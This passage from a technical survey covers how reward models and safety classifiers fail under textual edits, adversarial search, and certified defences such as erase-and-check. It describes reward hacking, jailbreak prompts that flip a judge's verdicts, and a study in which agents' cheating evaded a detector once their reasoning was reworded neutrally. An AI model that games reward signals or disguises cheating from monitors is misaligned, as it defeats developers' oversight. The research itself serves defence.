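Look-alike characters don't have this problem, since people can't see the difference. They still left all ten models between 51% and 63%, while GPT-4o fell only from 85% to 76%. This is a clean test of invariance, but it probably matters little for training, because a policy hardly ever writes Cyrillic letters inside English words.

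Models also differed in which edits affected them. Among the seven that return a number, the most accurate model on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits. One jailbreak prompt cut a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 90.6% to 8.2% but raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's from 91.4% to 95.9%. Neither larger models nor generative judges were consistently more robust.

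These accuracy figures understate the instability in two ways. First, some edits barely affected the rankings but changed the raw scores a lot, which can matter when a training algorithm uses the scores themselves. Second, the edits were not chosen to fool a particular model. A search over many edits would find rarer failures, as best-of-n sampling does, and *reWordBench* also predicts that edits tailored to a model would degrade its performance more.

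### Newer models and changes in confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that also detects changes too small to alter the ranking. It compares confidence, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after an edit. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the measure records a drop of 0.3, while ranking accuracy stays the same.

They report an effect size, the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To test for significance, they randomly flip the signs of the observed changes many times and count how often the flipped data show a loss at least as strong as the real one. This works because an edit with no systematic effect should be as likely to raise confidence as to lower it. They also correct for the number of tests.

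The effect size measures how consistent a loss is, not how large. An average loss of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.5, and so does an average loss of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A large effect size may therefore reflect a tiny loss that happens almost every time.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten edits, five to the prompt (such as typos or a random web link) and five to the responses. They count 21 of the models as failing on the chat questions. Confidence fell significantly in 22 models when the responses were translated, in 20 when words were replaced with synonyms, and in 11 when typos were added to the prompt. The models are therefore weakest against edits to the responses, which the policy controls.

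The results for appending a random web link show why the choice of measure matters. In *reWordBench*, the link lowered accuracy by no more than 2.2 points for any of the ten models. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, it significantly lowered the confidence of half of the 26 models.

Newer training seems to have fixed some weaknesses but not others across three generations of Skywork reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching responses to Markdown formatting had an effect size of 0.23 for the original model and 0.26 for its first update, but −0.49 for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose confidence rose. For synonyms, the effect sizes were 0.38, 0.44 and 0.45, respectively. By this measure, Skywork-Reward-V2 is no more robust to changes in wording than its predecessors, despite its much higher accuracy on RM-Bench.

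A good result in one test may not carry over to another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 showed no significant loss under any of the ten edits, but in reWordBench, keyboard typos cut its accuracy from 83.0% to 66.2%, the largest loss of any model under that edit. One likely reason is that reWordBench put typos in the responses as well as the prompts. That difference doesn't explain why the model lost 14.5 points under paraphrases in reWordBench but was almost unaffected by synonyms in the other test.

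Zang and colleagues also tested whether fragile reward models produce worse policies. They chose five reward models with low fragility and five with high fragility, and used each to train two policies, one on clean data and one on edited prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The more fragile the reward model, the less often the policy trained on edited data won (Spearman correlation −0.88).

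Picking models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The comparison also measures only how much the edits harmed training with a given reward model, since it compares each policy with a counterpart trained with the same reward model but without the edits. A reward model could do well on this measure and still produce a poor policy in both settings.

### Extra data or a consistency penalty

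*reWordBench* also tries to make a reward model more robust by training it on paraphrases. The training data, HelpSteer2, consists of responses with quality scores, so the basic loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the label rather than the Bradley–Terry loss. Llama-3-70B paraphrases each response y to give an altered copy T(y). There are then two ways to use the copy. In the formulas below, s is the label for the original response:

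loss with extra data = (r(y) − s)² + (r(T(y)) − s)²

loss with consistency penalty = (r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(T(y)))²

Extra data trains the model to give the paraphrase the same label as the original, while the penalty trains it to give both versions the same score, whatever that score is. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and reWordBench mostly uses α = 10.

Suppose the label is 4, and the model gives 3.5 to the original and 2.5 to the paraphrase. The loss with extra data is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The loss with the penalty is 0.25 + 10 × 1 = 10.25. Now suppose the model gives both versions 3. The loss with extra data is 2, because both scores are wrong by one point. The loss with the penalty is 1, because the two scores are equal and the penalty is zero.

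The extra data already contains a mild consistency penalty. One can rewrite its loss as

2 × (average of the two scores − s)² + ½ × (difference between the two scores)²

In the example this gives 2 × 1 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, as before. The difference between the scores has a quarter of the weight of the accuracy term here, but 10 times its weight in the explicit penalty. So the two methods differ mainly in how strongly they favour consistency over accuracy.

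A strong penalty can temporarily push a score in the wrong direction. In the example with scores of 3.5 and 2.5, extra data pushes both scores up towards 4. The penalty raises the paraphrase's score but lowers the original's, away from its label, because closing the gap reduces the loss more than correcting the error does. The first term pulls both scores towards 4 only once they are close together. If the paraphrase has changed the meaning, the two scores should differ, but the penalty still pulls them together.

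*reWordBench* compares the methods on the four parts of RewardBench. Chat Hard contains conversations whose responses differ subtly, Safety tests whether the model prefers appropriate refusals, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

| Part of benchmark | Training | Unaltered | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Extra data | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
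| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Extra data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

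The penalty gives the smallest drop in every part, but the drop overstates its benefit, because a model can also reduce its drop by doing worse on unaltered inputs. On Chat, the penalty shrinks the drop by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 come from higher accuracy on altered inputs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on unaltered ones. On Safety, the standard model is more accurate on both kinds of input, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. *reWordBench* suggests that the penalty didn't help there because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but HelpSteer2 has no explicit mathematics or code either, and the penalty helped on Reasoning.

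Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often inputs resemble the altered ones. On Chat, the penalty gives higher overall accuracy than standard training if more than about 42% of inputs resemble the altered ones, but it beats extra data only if more than about 58% do. Extra data beats standard training above about 19%. These figures assume that the benchmark measures accuracy on the unaltered inputs correctly, but reWordBench argues that overfitting inflates it, which would make the penalty more worthwhile than the figures suggest.

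More surprisingly, training on paraphrases also helped with very different edits. For edits other than paraphrase, the penalty cut the average drop from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard. The largest gains may not come from learning that paraphrases are equivalent, because the drop from paraphrases hardly changed on Chat Hard (6.6 against 6.4 points). A strong penalty may instead make the scores less responsive to changes of wording in general. That would also explain the lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, where some differences in wording matter.

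*reWordBench* tested different penalty strengths (α) on one edit, which quotes the better response above the prompt and tells the model to ignore the quotation. Without the penalty, the edit cut accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%. With α = 10 accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with α = 20 from 80.2% to 72.0%. The penalty modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs but greatly improved it on edited ones, although no paraphrase in the training data resembled this edit. The gain doesn't extend to every kind of edit, and later work found that training on paraphrases helps little against edits chosen by search.

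### Effects on the policy's answers

A more robust reward model is useful mainly if it leads to better outputs. *reWordBench* tested this with best-of-64 sampling, using the standard and penalised reward models to pick from the same policy's answers. Two language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged which pick was better. The paper also fine-tuned the policy on each reward model's best-of-64 picks and compared single answers from the resulting policies. Both judges favoured the penalised reward model in every setting, with win rates of up to 59%.

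Language model judges often favour longer answers, so reWordBench repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or word pieces). For best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, the penalised model won 58% and 57% of the time with Llama as the judge, but 50% and 54% with Qwen. For the fine-tuned policy, it won 52% and 47%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the standard error is about 3 to 5 percentage points.

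reWordBench concludes that the penalised model still does better, but the evidence after controlling for length is thin. The less favourable judge is also the more independent one, since Llama-3-70B had written the paraphrases for training the penalised model. No people rated the answers. The results suggest that the penalty doesn't harm the policy's answers and may improve them somewhat. They don't show how it would hold up under reinforcement learning.

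### Correcting a trained reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds a correction to the score of a finished reward model instead of retraining it. Among other edits, it tests fixed phrases that resemble the "# good" and "# bad" comments. One example takes two answers to a question about the Declaration of Independence and adds a warning to the better one that it may be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. The reward model then prefers the worse answer.

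The correction uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the reward model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small learned formula turns these features into a number and adds it to the score. It is trained to restore the right order in altered pairs, with a penalty for changing the scores of unaltered ones.

For two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the correction restored the right preference in 81–95% of pairs with added phrases and kept at least 93% of the right preferences in unaltered pairs. It restored only 21–59% for paraphrases, but these were a harder case because *Preference Instability in Reward Models* had used the model's own gradients to find paraphrases that reversed its preference. An added phrase activates a few distinctive features, whereas the effect of a paraphrase is spread over many words. The researchers included only pairs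 in which the edit had reversed the preference, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail.

### Rewriting the reasoning in agent transcripts

Wording can also mislead a classifier that is supposed to judge actions. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector to judge from transcripts whether AI agents had cheated on command-line tasks. Each transcript contains the agent's written reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts, the detector caught 83% of the cheating ones.

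They then took 30 transcripts in which the detector had correctly found cheating and had the language model Claude Haiku rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language. The commands stayed the same, so the agent still cheated. Seven of the 30 transcripts (23%) escaped detection, and the detector's average estimate of the probability of cheating fell from 0.89 to 0.62. With so few transcripts, the true evasion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%.

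Changing the format had almost no effect on this detector. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random cheating transcript above a random honest one, was 0.947, and removing or shuffling the markers that separate commands from reasoning lowered it by at most 0.005. Removing the reasoning itself lowered the AUC to 0.621. Belenky and colleagues trained a second detector without any reasoning text, and it reached 0.763. The commands contain more evidence than the second detector used, because large language models acting as judges reached 0.917 without the reasoning, though on a somewhat easier set of honest transcripts. The small detector seems to have relied on the agent's description of its actions because that was easier to learn from.

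This edit is more worrying than a typo because an agent can easily produce it. If a developer subtracted the detector's verdict from the reward, training would favour agents that cheat and describe their cheating in neutral terms. Belenky and colleagues propose two remedies, which they haven't yet tested. One is to add altered transcripts to the detector's training data with their original labels, for example transcripts with paraphrased reasoning, extra irrelevant actions or reordered actions. The other is to penalise changes in the detector's internal representation when its input changes slightly, which resembles the consistency penalty in reWordBench.

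The proposed reordering of actions needs care because, unlike paraphrasing the reasoning, it may change what the agent did. An agent that opens the file of expected answers before submitting its work may have cheated, while one that opens it afterwards may only be checking the result.

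## Edits chosen to raise the score

reWordBench applies the same edits to every reward classifier, so it measures average-case robustness, meaning how well a classifier copes with typical changes. Optimisation is harsher, because it keeps whatever raises the score and discards the rest. Worst-case robustness concerns how much the most favourable edit can add. To estimate it, researchers attack a particular classifier. They make many small edits to a bad answer, keep the versions that score highest, and then edit those again.

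### Why a search finds more than a list

An average-case test measures the mean of r(T(y)) − r(y) over some set of edits T, while a worst-case test looks for the maximum over the same set, which can be much larger than the mean.

Suppose that replacing a random word changes an answer's score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average-case test would find almost nothing wrong. But if the changes follow a bell curve, the best of 16 random replacements raises the score by about 0.18. Repeating this selection for twelve rounds adds about 2.1 points if every round gains as much as the first. An answer that started 2 points behind a better one would overtake it. Twelve random replacements without selection would typically move the score by only about 0.35, up or down.

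No one can try every possible edit to a long answer, so a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum score. If an attack fails, a longer or cleverer one may still succeed.

The attacker can also be a person. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to filter out a story-writing model's continuations in which someone was injured. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes three rounds of attack on the classifier. Contractors first wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier passed as safe. A language model then paraphrased these sentences. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training data.

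This training doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant; one only implied that a character's father was already dead. On about 100,000 ordinary examples, however, every version of the classifier missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious ones, so even a test of that size couldn't distinguish a classifier that people fooled in 13 minutes from one that took them 26.

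### Four kinds of edit

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use automated searches instead of contractors. They attack reward models as well as the models that rank documents in search engines, because an attack on either has a clear criterion of success: a bad text outscores a good one. They test four kinds of edit:

- Character and word edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
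- Gradient-guided swaps use the classifier's own weights to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score most. The method is called HotFlip, and it usually produces nonsense.
- Fluent substitutions replace words with alternatives that a separate language model finds plausible in context.
- Inserted sentences come from unrelated sources, such as Wikipedia.

For the first three kinds, Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected response from the benchmark RewardBench 2, and the attack succeeds if the edited version outscores the good response. For inserted sentences, they edit the good response instead and count any rise in its score as a success, since an irrelevant sentence adds no value.

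The search works on 16 versions of a response at a time. In each step it makes 16 variants of each version, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16, up to 8 of which can come from the previous step. It stops when a version scores higher than the good response, or after 512 steps. A failed attack scores about 131,000 variants of a single response. In the reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper, the policy produces only four responses per prompt. The attack tries far more variants of any one answer, though a policy can transfer what it learns from one prompt to others.

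The large budget matters because a weak attack can make a model look safe. When limited to 128 steps and 8 versions at a time, character and word edits succeeded in 72% of attacks on an ordinary document retriever and only 9% of attacks on one trained to resist them. With the full budget, the success rate rose to nearly 100% for the ordinary retriever and 78% for the trained one, so most of the apparent protection came from the attack stopping early.

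Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones, which makes 300 attacks for each kind of edit to rejected responses. They first removed every prompt on which any of the models already preferred a rejected response, so no attack can succeed because of an existing error. The filter probably also favours prompts where the good response scores much higher than the rejected ones, so attacks on typical prompts may need fewer edits.

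### Penalising only increases

The matching training methods show the reward model altered copies during training. For each response y, Tamber and colleagues make a copy T(y) with a single character or word edit, gradient-guided swap or inserted sentence. They then add a squared hinge penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = w × max(0, r(T(y)) − r(y))²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original scores 1.0, a copy that scores 1.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25w, and a copy that scores 0.5 incurs none. The consistency penalty in reWordBench would be the same for both copies, because it penalizes any difference between the scores.

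The hinge penalty turns the requirement of no free gain into a loss term. It has an advantage over a consistency penalty when an edit does real damage. If a random deletion removes a "not", the score can fall as far as it should without increasing the loss. But the hinge penalty does not discourage undeserved drops in score.

Squaring also makes the penalty for small increases disproportionately small. The penalty for a rise of 0.5 is 25 times the penalty for a rise of 0.1, so five separate rises of 0.1 are penalized only a fifth as much in total as one rise of 0.5. An attack that can make hundreds of edits needs only a small gain from each.

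Another method changes the model's internal representation of the text. A language model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. In projected gradient descent (PGD) training, the developer shifts these vectors slightly in a direction that increases the loss:

loss = L(original embeddings) + L(shifted embeddings)

The method first shifts the text's embeddings to a random point within a distance ε of the original. It then takes one step in the direction that raises the loss most, and if the result is beyond ε, moves it back to that limit. This takes less compute than searching through words, because the model's gradient gives the direction. However, the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, so resisting them may not help against real edits.

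Tamber and colleagues also train on paraphrases, with the same kind of consistency penalty as reWordBench. Their combined method uses PGD and the three hinge penalties but leaves out paraphrases. To save computation, it picks one of the three kinds of text edit at random for each response.

### Results for reward models

The table shows the attack success rate for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of edits in parentheses. The last column shows average accuracy on two ordinary preference benchmarks.

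| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent substitutions | Inserted sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
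| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and raised the average number of edits from 98 to 276. These averages count each failed attack as 512 edits. Among successful attacks alone, the average rose from about 68 to about 136. This probably still understates the improvement, since the responses that still beat the good one were presumably the easiest to edit.

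Unlike the consistency penalty in reWordBench, adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly here, by 0.4 points for the combined model relative to the standard one. Training can also bring the success rate below 62.7%. With a larger penalty weight, training on gradient-guided swaps alone lowered success to 30% for character and word edits, 42% for gradient-guided swaps and 90% for fluent substitutions, and the model's accuracy was 62.8%. This model was less resistant to inserted sentences than the combined model, and they still raised its score 1.04% of the time.

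Training against one kind of edit protects unevenly against other kinds. Training on gradient-guided swaps helped a lot against character and word edits, although those edits look quite different from the swaps. PGD, which Tamber and colleagues describe as a current standard for language models, helped only modestly, and stronger PGD training didn't reliably reduce the effect of inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences made the reward model somewhat harder to attack in other ways, but it made a document reranker slightly easier to attack with character and word edits.

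Fluent substitutions are the most worrying, because a policy writes fluent text. They still succeed in 97% of attacks after combined training, and they need fewer edits than the other kinds. But not all of these successes are errors by the reward model. The search doesn't require substitutions to preserve meaning, and after dozens of them the meaning has often changed. In one published example, a response that gave instructions for producing hateful content scored higher as substitutions turned its last lines into a warning that such content was illegal. The edited response was still bad, but part of the gain may have been deserved. People would have to judge the edited responses anew to find out how much.

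Larger or more accurate models aren't reliably safer. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without adversarial training. Character and word edits succeeded in 86% of attacks on the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% with 3 billion and 84% with 8 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the combined model of the same size, so more preference data may give some of the same protection, but the result for the largest model suggests that this protection isn't reliable.

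### The dispute over paraphrases

In reWordBench, training on paraphrases also protected reward models against very different edits. Tamber and colleagues found almost no such benefit, with the success rate of every kind of edit falling by less than 1.5 percentage points. The two results may be compatible because the tests measure different things.

reWordBench makes one fixed edit, usually to both responses, and checks whether the ranking changes. The search edits only the rejected response and can make hundreds of chosen edits. Suppose that paraphrase training halves the effect of wording on every score. Many fixed edits would then be too weak to change a ranking, and accuracy in reWordBench would improve considerably. A search would need about twice as many edits, but if it used to need fewer than 100 and has a budget of 512, it would still nearly always succeed.

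The edit counts partly support this reading. Paraphrase training raised the average number of edits by 26–31% for the three kinds of searched edit. But a larger penalty weight didn't raise it further, and the gain disappeared for gradient-guided swaps, so some of the gain may be noise.

Tamber and colleagues also tested single edits and again saw little benefit from paraphrase training, which seems to count against this explanation. But they counted every rise in score, however small, so halving the size of all changes would leave the number of rises the same.

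The strength of the penalty may also matter. reWordBench mostly used a weight of 10 and accepted lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tamber and colleagues considered only weights that kept the loss on clean held-out data below that of standard training, so they used weights of about 0.001 for their reward model. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the right weight depends on the scale of the scores and the rest of the loss; the same selection rule gave a weight of about 2,000 for a document retriever. But the rule excludes reWordBench's approach of giving up some ordinary accuracy for stability.

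Training one reward model at a wide range of paraphrase weights, including weights that reduce accuracy, and testing each version on both the fixed list of edits and the search would settle the disagreement. If a heavy penalty greatly increased the number of edits the search needs, the strength of the penalty would explain the disagreement. If it improved results only on the fixed list, paraphrase training would protect against typical edits but not against edits chosen to raise the score. The second possibility is the safer assumption for a developer who plans to optimise hard against a classifier.

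### Effects on a trained policy

Resistance to nonsense edits would be of little use if policies never produced them, so Tamber and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, using either a standard reward model or one that had undergone combined adversarial training. Both the policy and the reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

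With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a coefficient of 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The preferred policies also tended to drift less from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. Tamber and colleagues interpret these results as reduced reward hacking. Less drift could also mean that the reward model gave the policy less to learn, but that explanation fits less well with the better answers.

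The improvement is statistically significant but small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning. Against the untrained starting model, the policy from the standard reward model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%, while the policy from the adversarially trained reward model won 57.5% and lost 38.4%. The significance test accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a second run could give a different gap.

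It is also unclear whether robustness caused the improvement, because the adversarially trained reward model of this size was 0.9 points more accurate on ordinary benchmarks than the standard one. A version with stronger adversarial training gives better evidence that robustness helped. Its policies did about as well as those from the medium-strength version, even though it was only 0.2 points more accurate than the standard reward model and had a slightly higher loss on clean data. Still, the defence worked best against garbled text, which policies seldom write, and worst against fluent substitutions. The experiment doesn't identify which faults disappeared from the policy's outputs.

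### Using a classifier to find its own failures

All these attacks edit an existing answer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which instead generates a new answer that the reward model misjudges. REFORM needs no list of edits, so it can find weaknesses that the developer didn't think of.

To find good answers with undeservedly low scores, they start with a policy that usually answers well. At each position, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text with each of them, and the method picks the token with the lowest value of

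score − α × log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and leads to a score of 1.0, while another has a probability of 0.05 and a score of 0.4. With α = 0.1, the values are 1.07 and 0.70, so the method picks the unlikely token with the low score. With α = 0.5, they are 1.35 and 1.90, so it picks the likely one.

To find bad answers with undeservedly high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang reverse the method. They train a policy on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it tends to answer badly, and pick tokens that raise the score. In both cases the reward model has to score unfinished text, which its training didn't prepare it for. They accept this as an imperfect shortcut.

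They do this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They keep a generated answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly, add it to the training data with the correct label, and train a new reward model from scratch. One data set grew by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. That is about two new pairs for each selected one, so the total may include answers that the filter removed. RRM, another augmentation method they compare with REFORM, used 340,296 pairs.

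Retraining from scratch was essential. On the safety data set PKU BeaverTails, the original reward model ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly and the retrained one 67.0%. Continuing to train the original model on only the new examples reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

The researchers tested robustness by rewriting good answers, either adding padding or capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. In a later workshop version, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by an average of 35–45% across two data sets and two reward models. The new models did slightly worse with capitals. On average, they were also more robust than reward models trained with RRM.

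These tests overlap with what the search finds. One of the search's published examples, a refusal full of erratic capitals and misspellings, resembles two of the four rewrites. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the new reward models would do against a fresh search, and Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim universal robustness. Their method also found fewer failures among bad answers than among good ones. It found more when the policy proposed ten or more tokens at a time, but the text became less readable.

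Policies trained with the new reward models were about as readable as before, though training on such examples might have taught the reward models to approve of garbled text. A language model also rated the policies about as harmless as before or slightly more so. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy that starts out writing clearly won't begin to garble its answers, because the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. The new training pairs support this argument, because each ranks a garbled refusal above a harmful answer but not above a clear refusal, so it doesn't reward garbling.

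### A guarantee from erasing tokens

Adversarial training makes attacks harder but can't rule them out. For some yes/no classifiers, researchers can prove that no edit within a stated limit will change the verdict. The simplest method is erase-and-check, which *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced to detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

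Suppose an attacker appends up to d tokens of nonsense to a harmful request so that a safety filter will pass it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the whole text.

If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the erased versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure flags every such attacked version, whatever the added tokens are. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter catches without one. Without an attack, the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of harmful requests when used as the filter, and a small classifier trained for the purpose caught all 120 test requests. Without the procedure, an attack with 20 added tokens got every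 harmful request past the small classifier.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Take a 20-token request to which an attacker has added 5 tokens, and let d = 5:

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check, 25 tokens | Versions to check, 500 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the end | 6 | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 116 | 2,491 |
| Scattered anywhere | 68,406 | about 258 billion |

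The procedure erases every stretch of one to five tokens in turn to handle a single block, and every possible set of up to five tokens to handle scattered ones. Kumar and colleagues found that checking scattered sets of up to six tokens took an average of 28 seconds per request, even with the small classifier and short requests.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless request with an independent probability of 0.1%, the procedure would flag the request 0.6% of the time with 6 checks, 11% with 116, and practically always with 68,406. Real errors aren't independent, since the versions are similar. Kumar and colleagues kept the small classifier's accuracy on harmless requests at 98% or more in all three settings by including erased versions of harmless requests in its training data.

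Faster variants check only some of the versions. In one test, checking a random 30% of them caught over 90% of attacked requests, but this gives up the guarantee. Even the full guarantee covers only added tokens, because erasing tokens won't restore a word of the original request that an attacker has replaced.

The procedure relies on harmless text staying harmless when some of it is missing. This is usually true, though erasing "never" from a safety warning can turn it into dangerous advice. A good answer, however, can become a bad one when a small part is erased, such as the final number in a correct solution or the "not" in a correct statement. Giving each answer the lowest score among its erased versions would prevent added text from raising a graded score, but almost every good answer would then score low, and the classifier would lose most of its ability to tell good answers from bad.

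### A guarantee from random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that also covers replaced and deleted tokens. The procedure makes many copies of a text, deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p, and runs a classifier on every copy. The verdict is the class predicted most often, unless the developer sets thresholds that favour one class.

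To see why this limits an attacker, suppose someone replaces k tokens. With probability pᵏ, random deletion removes all k of those positions, and what remains is the same as if no one had touched the text. The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for the original verdict by at most 1 − pᵏ. With two classes and a simple majority, the verdict is safe as long as

original share − (1 − pᵏ) ≥ 0.5

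Huang and colleagues prove the same limit for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. If the classifier deletes 90% of tokens from each copy and 98% of the copies receive the same verdict, six edits cannot lower that share below 51%, so the verdict does not change. Seven edits could lower it to 46%, which is no longer a majority, so the guarantee covers at most six edits.

Computing the true vote share would require testing every possible pattern of deletions, so the procedure estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. In a test on malicious programs, the procedure certified correct verdicts for 91% of files against up to 128 edited bytes, using about 1,000 classifier calls per file. Checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ calls. But at 1,000 calls per answer, scoring 300,000 answers in a reinforcement learning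 run would take 300 million calls.

The amount of deletion is a bigger obstacle for judging answers. Under a simple majority, the procedure must delete at least 99.4% of the text to give any guarantee against 128 edits. A program file may be long enough for the remainder to contain signs of malicious code, but a 500-token answer would have about three tokens left. Even a guarantee against six edits requires deleting all but about 50 of the 500 tokens, which might be enough to recognise a dangerous topic but not to check a proof.

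The guarantee also covers every edit within the limit, including edits that should change the verdict. This is suitable for detecting malicious software, because an attacker who wants to evade detection also wants the program to keep working. In a classifier of correct answers, it would enforce excessive invariance, because a guarantee against six edits would keep the verdict the same even if inserting "not" made a correct answer wrong.

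## Training pairs that separate quality from surface features

Unlike typos or appended nonsense, length and formatting help predict which answer people preferred in ordinary preference data, so a classifier that adds points for them fits its training data well. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in training but isn't what makes an answer better.

### How preference data teach shortcuts

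Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, examined 700,000 preference pairs from eight public data sets and found that the preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. They describe the problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers together determine how much better one answer meets the request, while the answers alone determine how they differ in surface features, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. An arrow runs from the quality difference to the preference label, and the question is whether a second arrow runs from the surface features to the label. If quality and the surface features always go together, a model with the second arrow fits the labels as well as one without it.

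Real data is less extreme, but a classifier's estimate of quality is also imperfect. Suppose the classifier's estimate of which answer has the better content matches the label in 75 of 100 pairs, and the longer answer wins in 80 of them:

| | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content estimate favours the preferred answer | 60 | 15 |
| Content estimate favours the rejected answer | 20 | 5 |

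Content and length point to different answers in 35 pairs, and the longer answer wins 20 of those. If the score adds points for content and points for length, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest with 1.10 points for content and 1.39 for length, so the classifier picks the longer answer in every pair. It is right 80% of the time on data like this, but only 50% of the time on data where length is unrelated to quality. The content estimate alone would be right 75% of the time in both cases.

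Collecting more such pairs wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of features. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs with the same kind of loss. It also shows that length usually gets some weight if the length difference correlates with the quality difference, even when winners aren't longer on average.

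Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with different surface features. Training treats each answer in a tie as the winner half the time. Adding 100 ties of equal content and unequal length to the example changes the best weights to 1.00 for content and 0.53 for length, so the classifier now prefers the answer with better content even when the other is longer. Its accuracy on the original kind of data falls from 80% to 75%, so it would look worse on an ordinary test.

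Benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict the label, without choosing candidates in advance. In one of the benchmark's six parts, nine of the ten strongest predictors were structural features, mainly length and formatting, rather than particular words.

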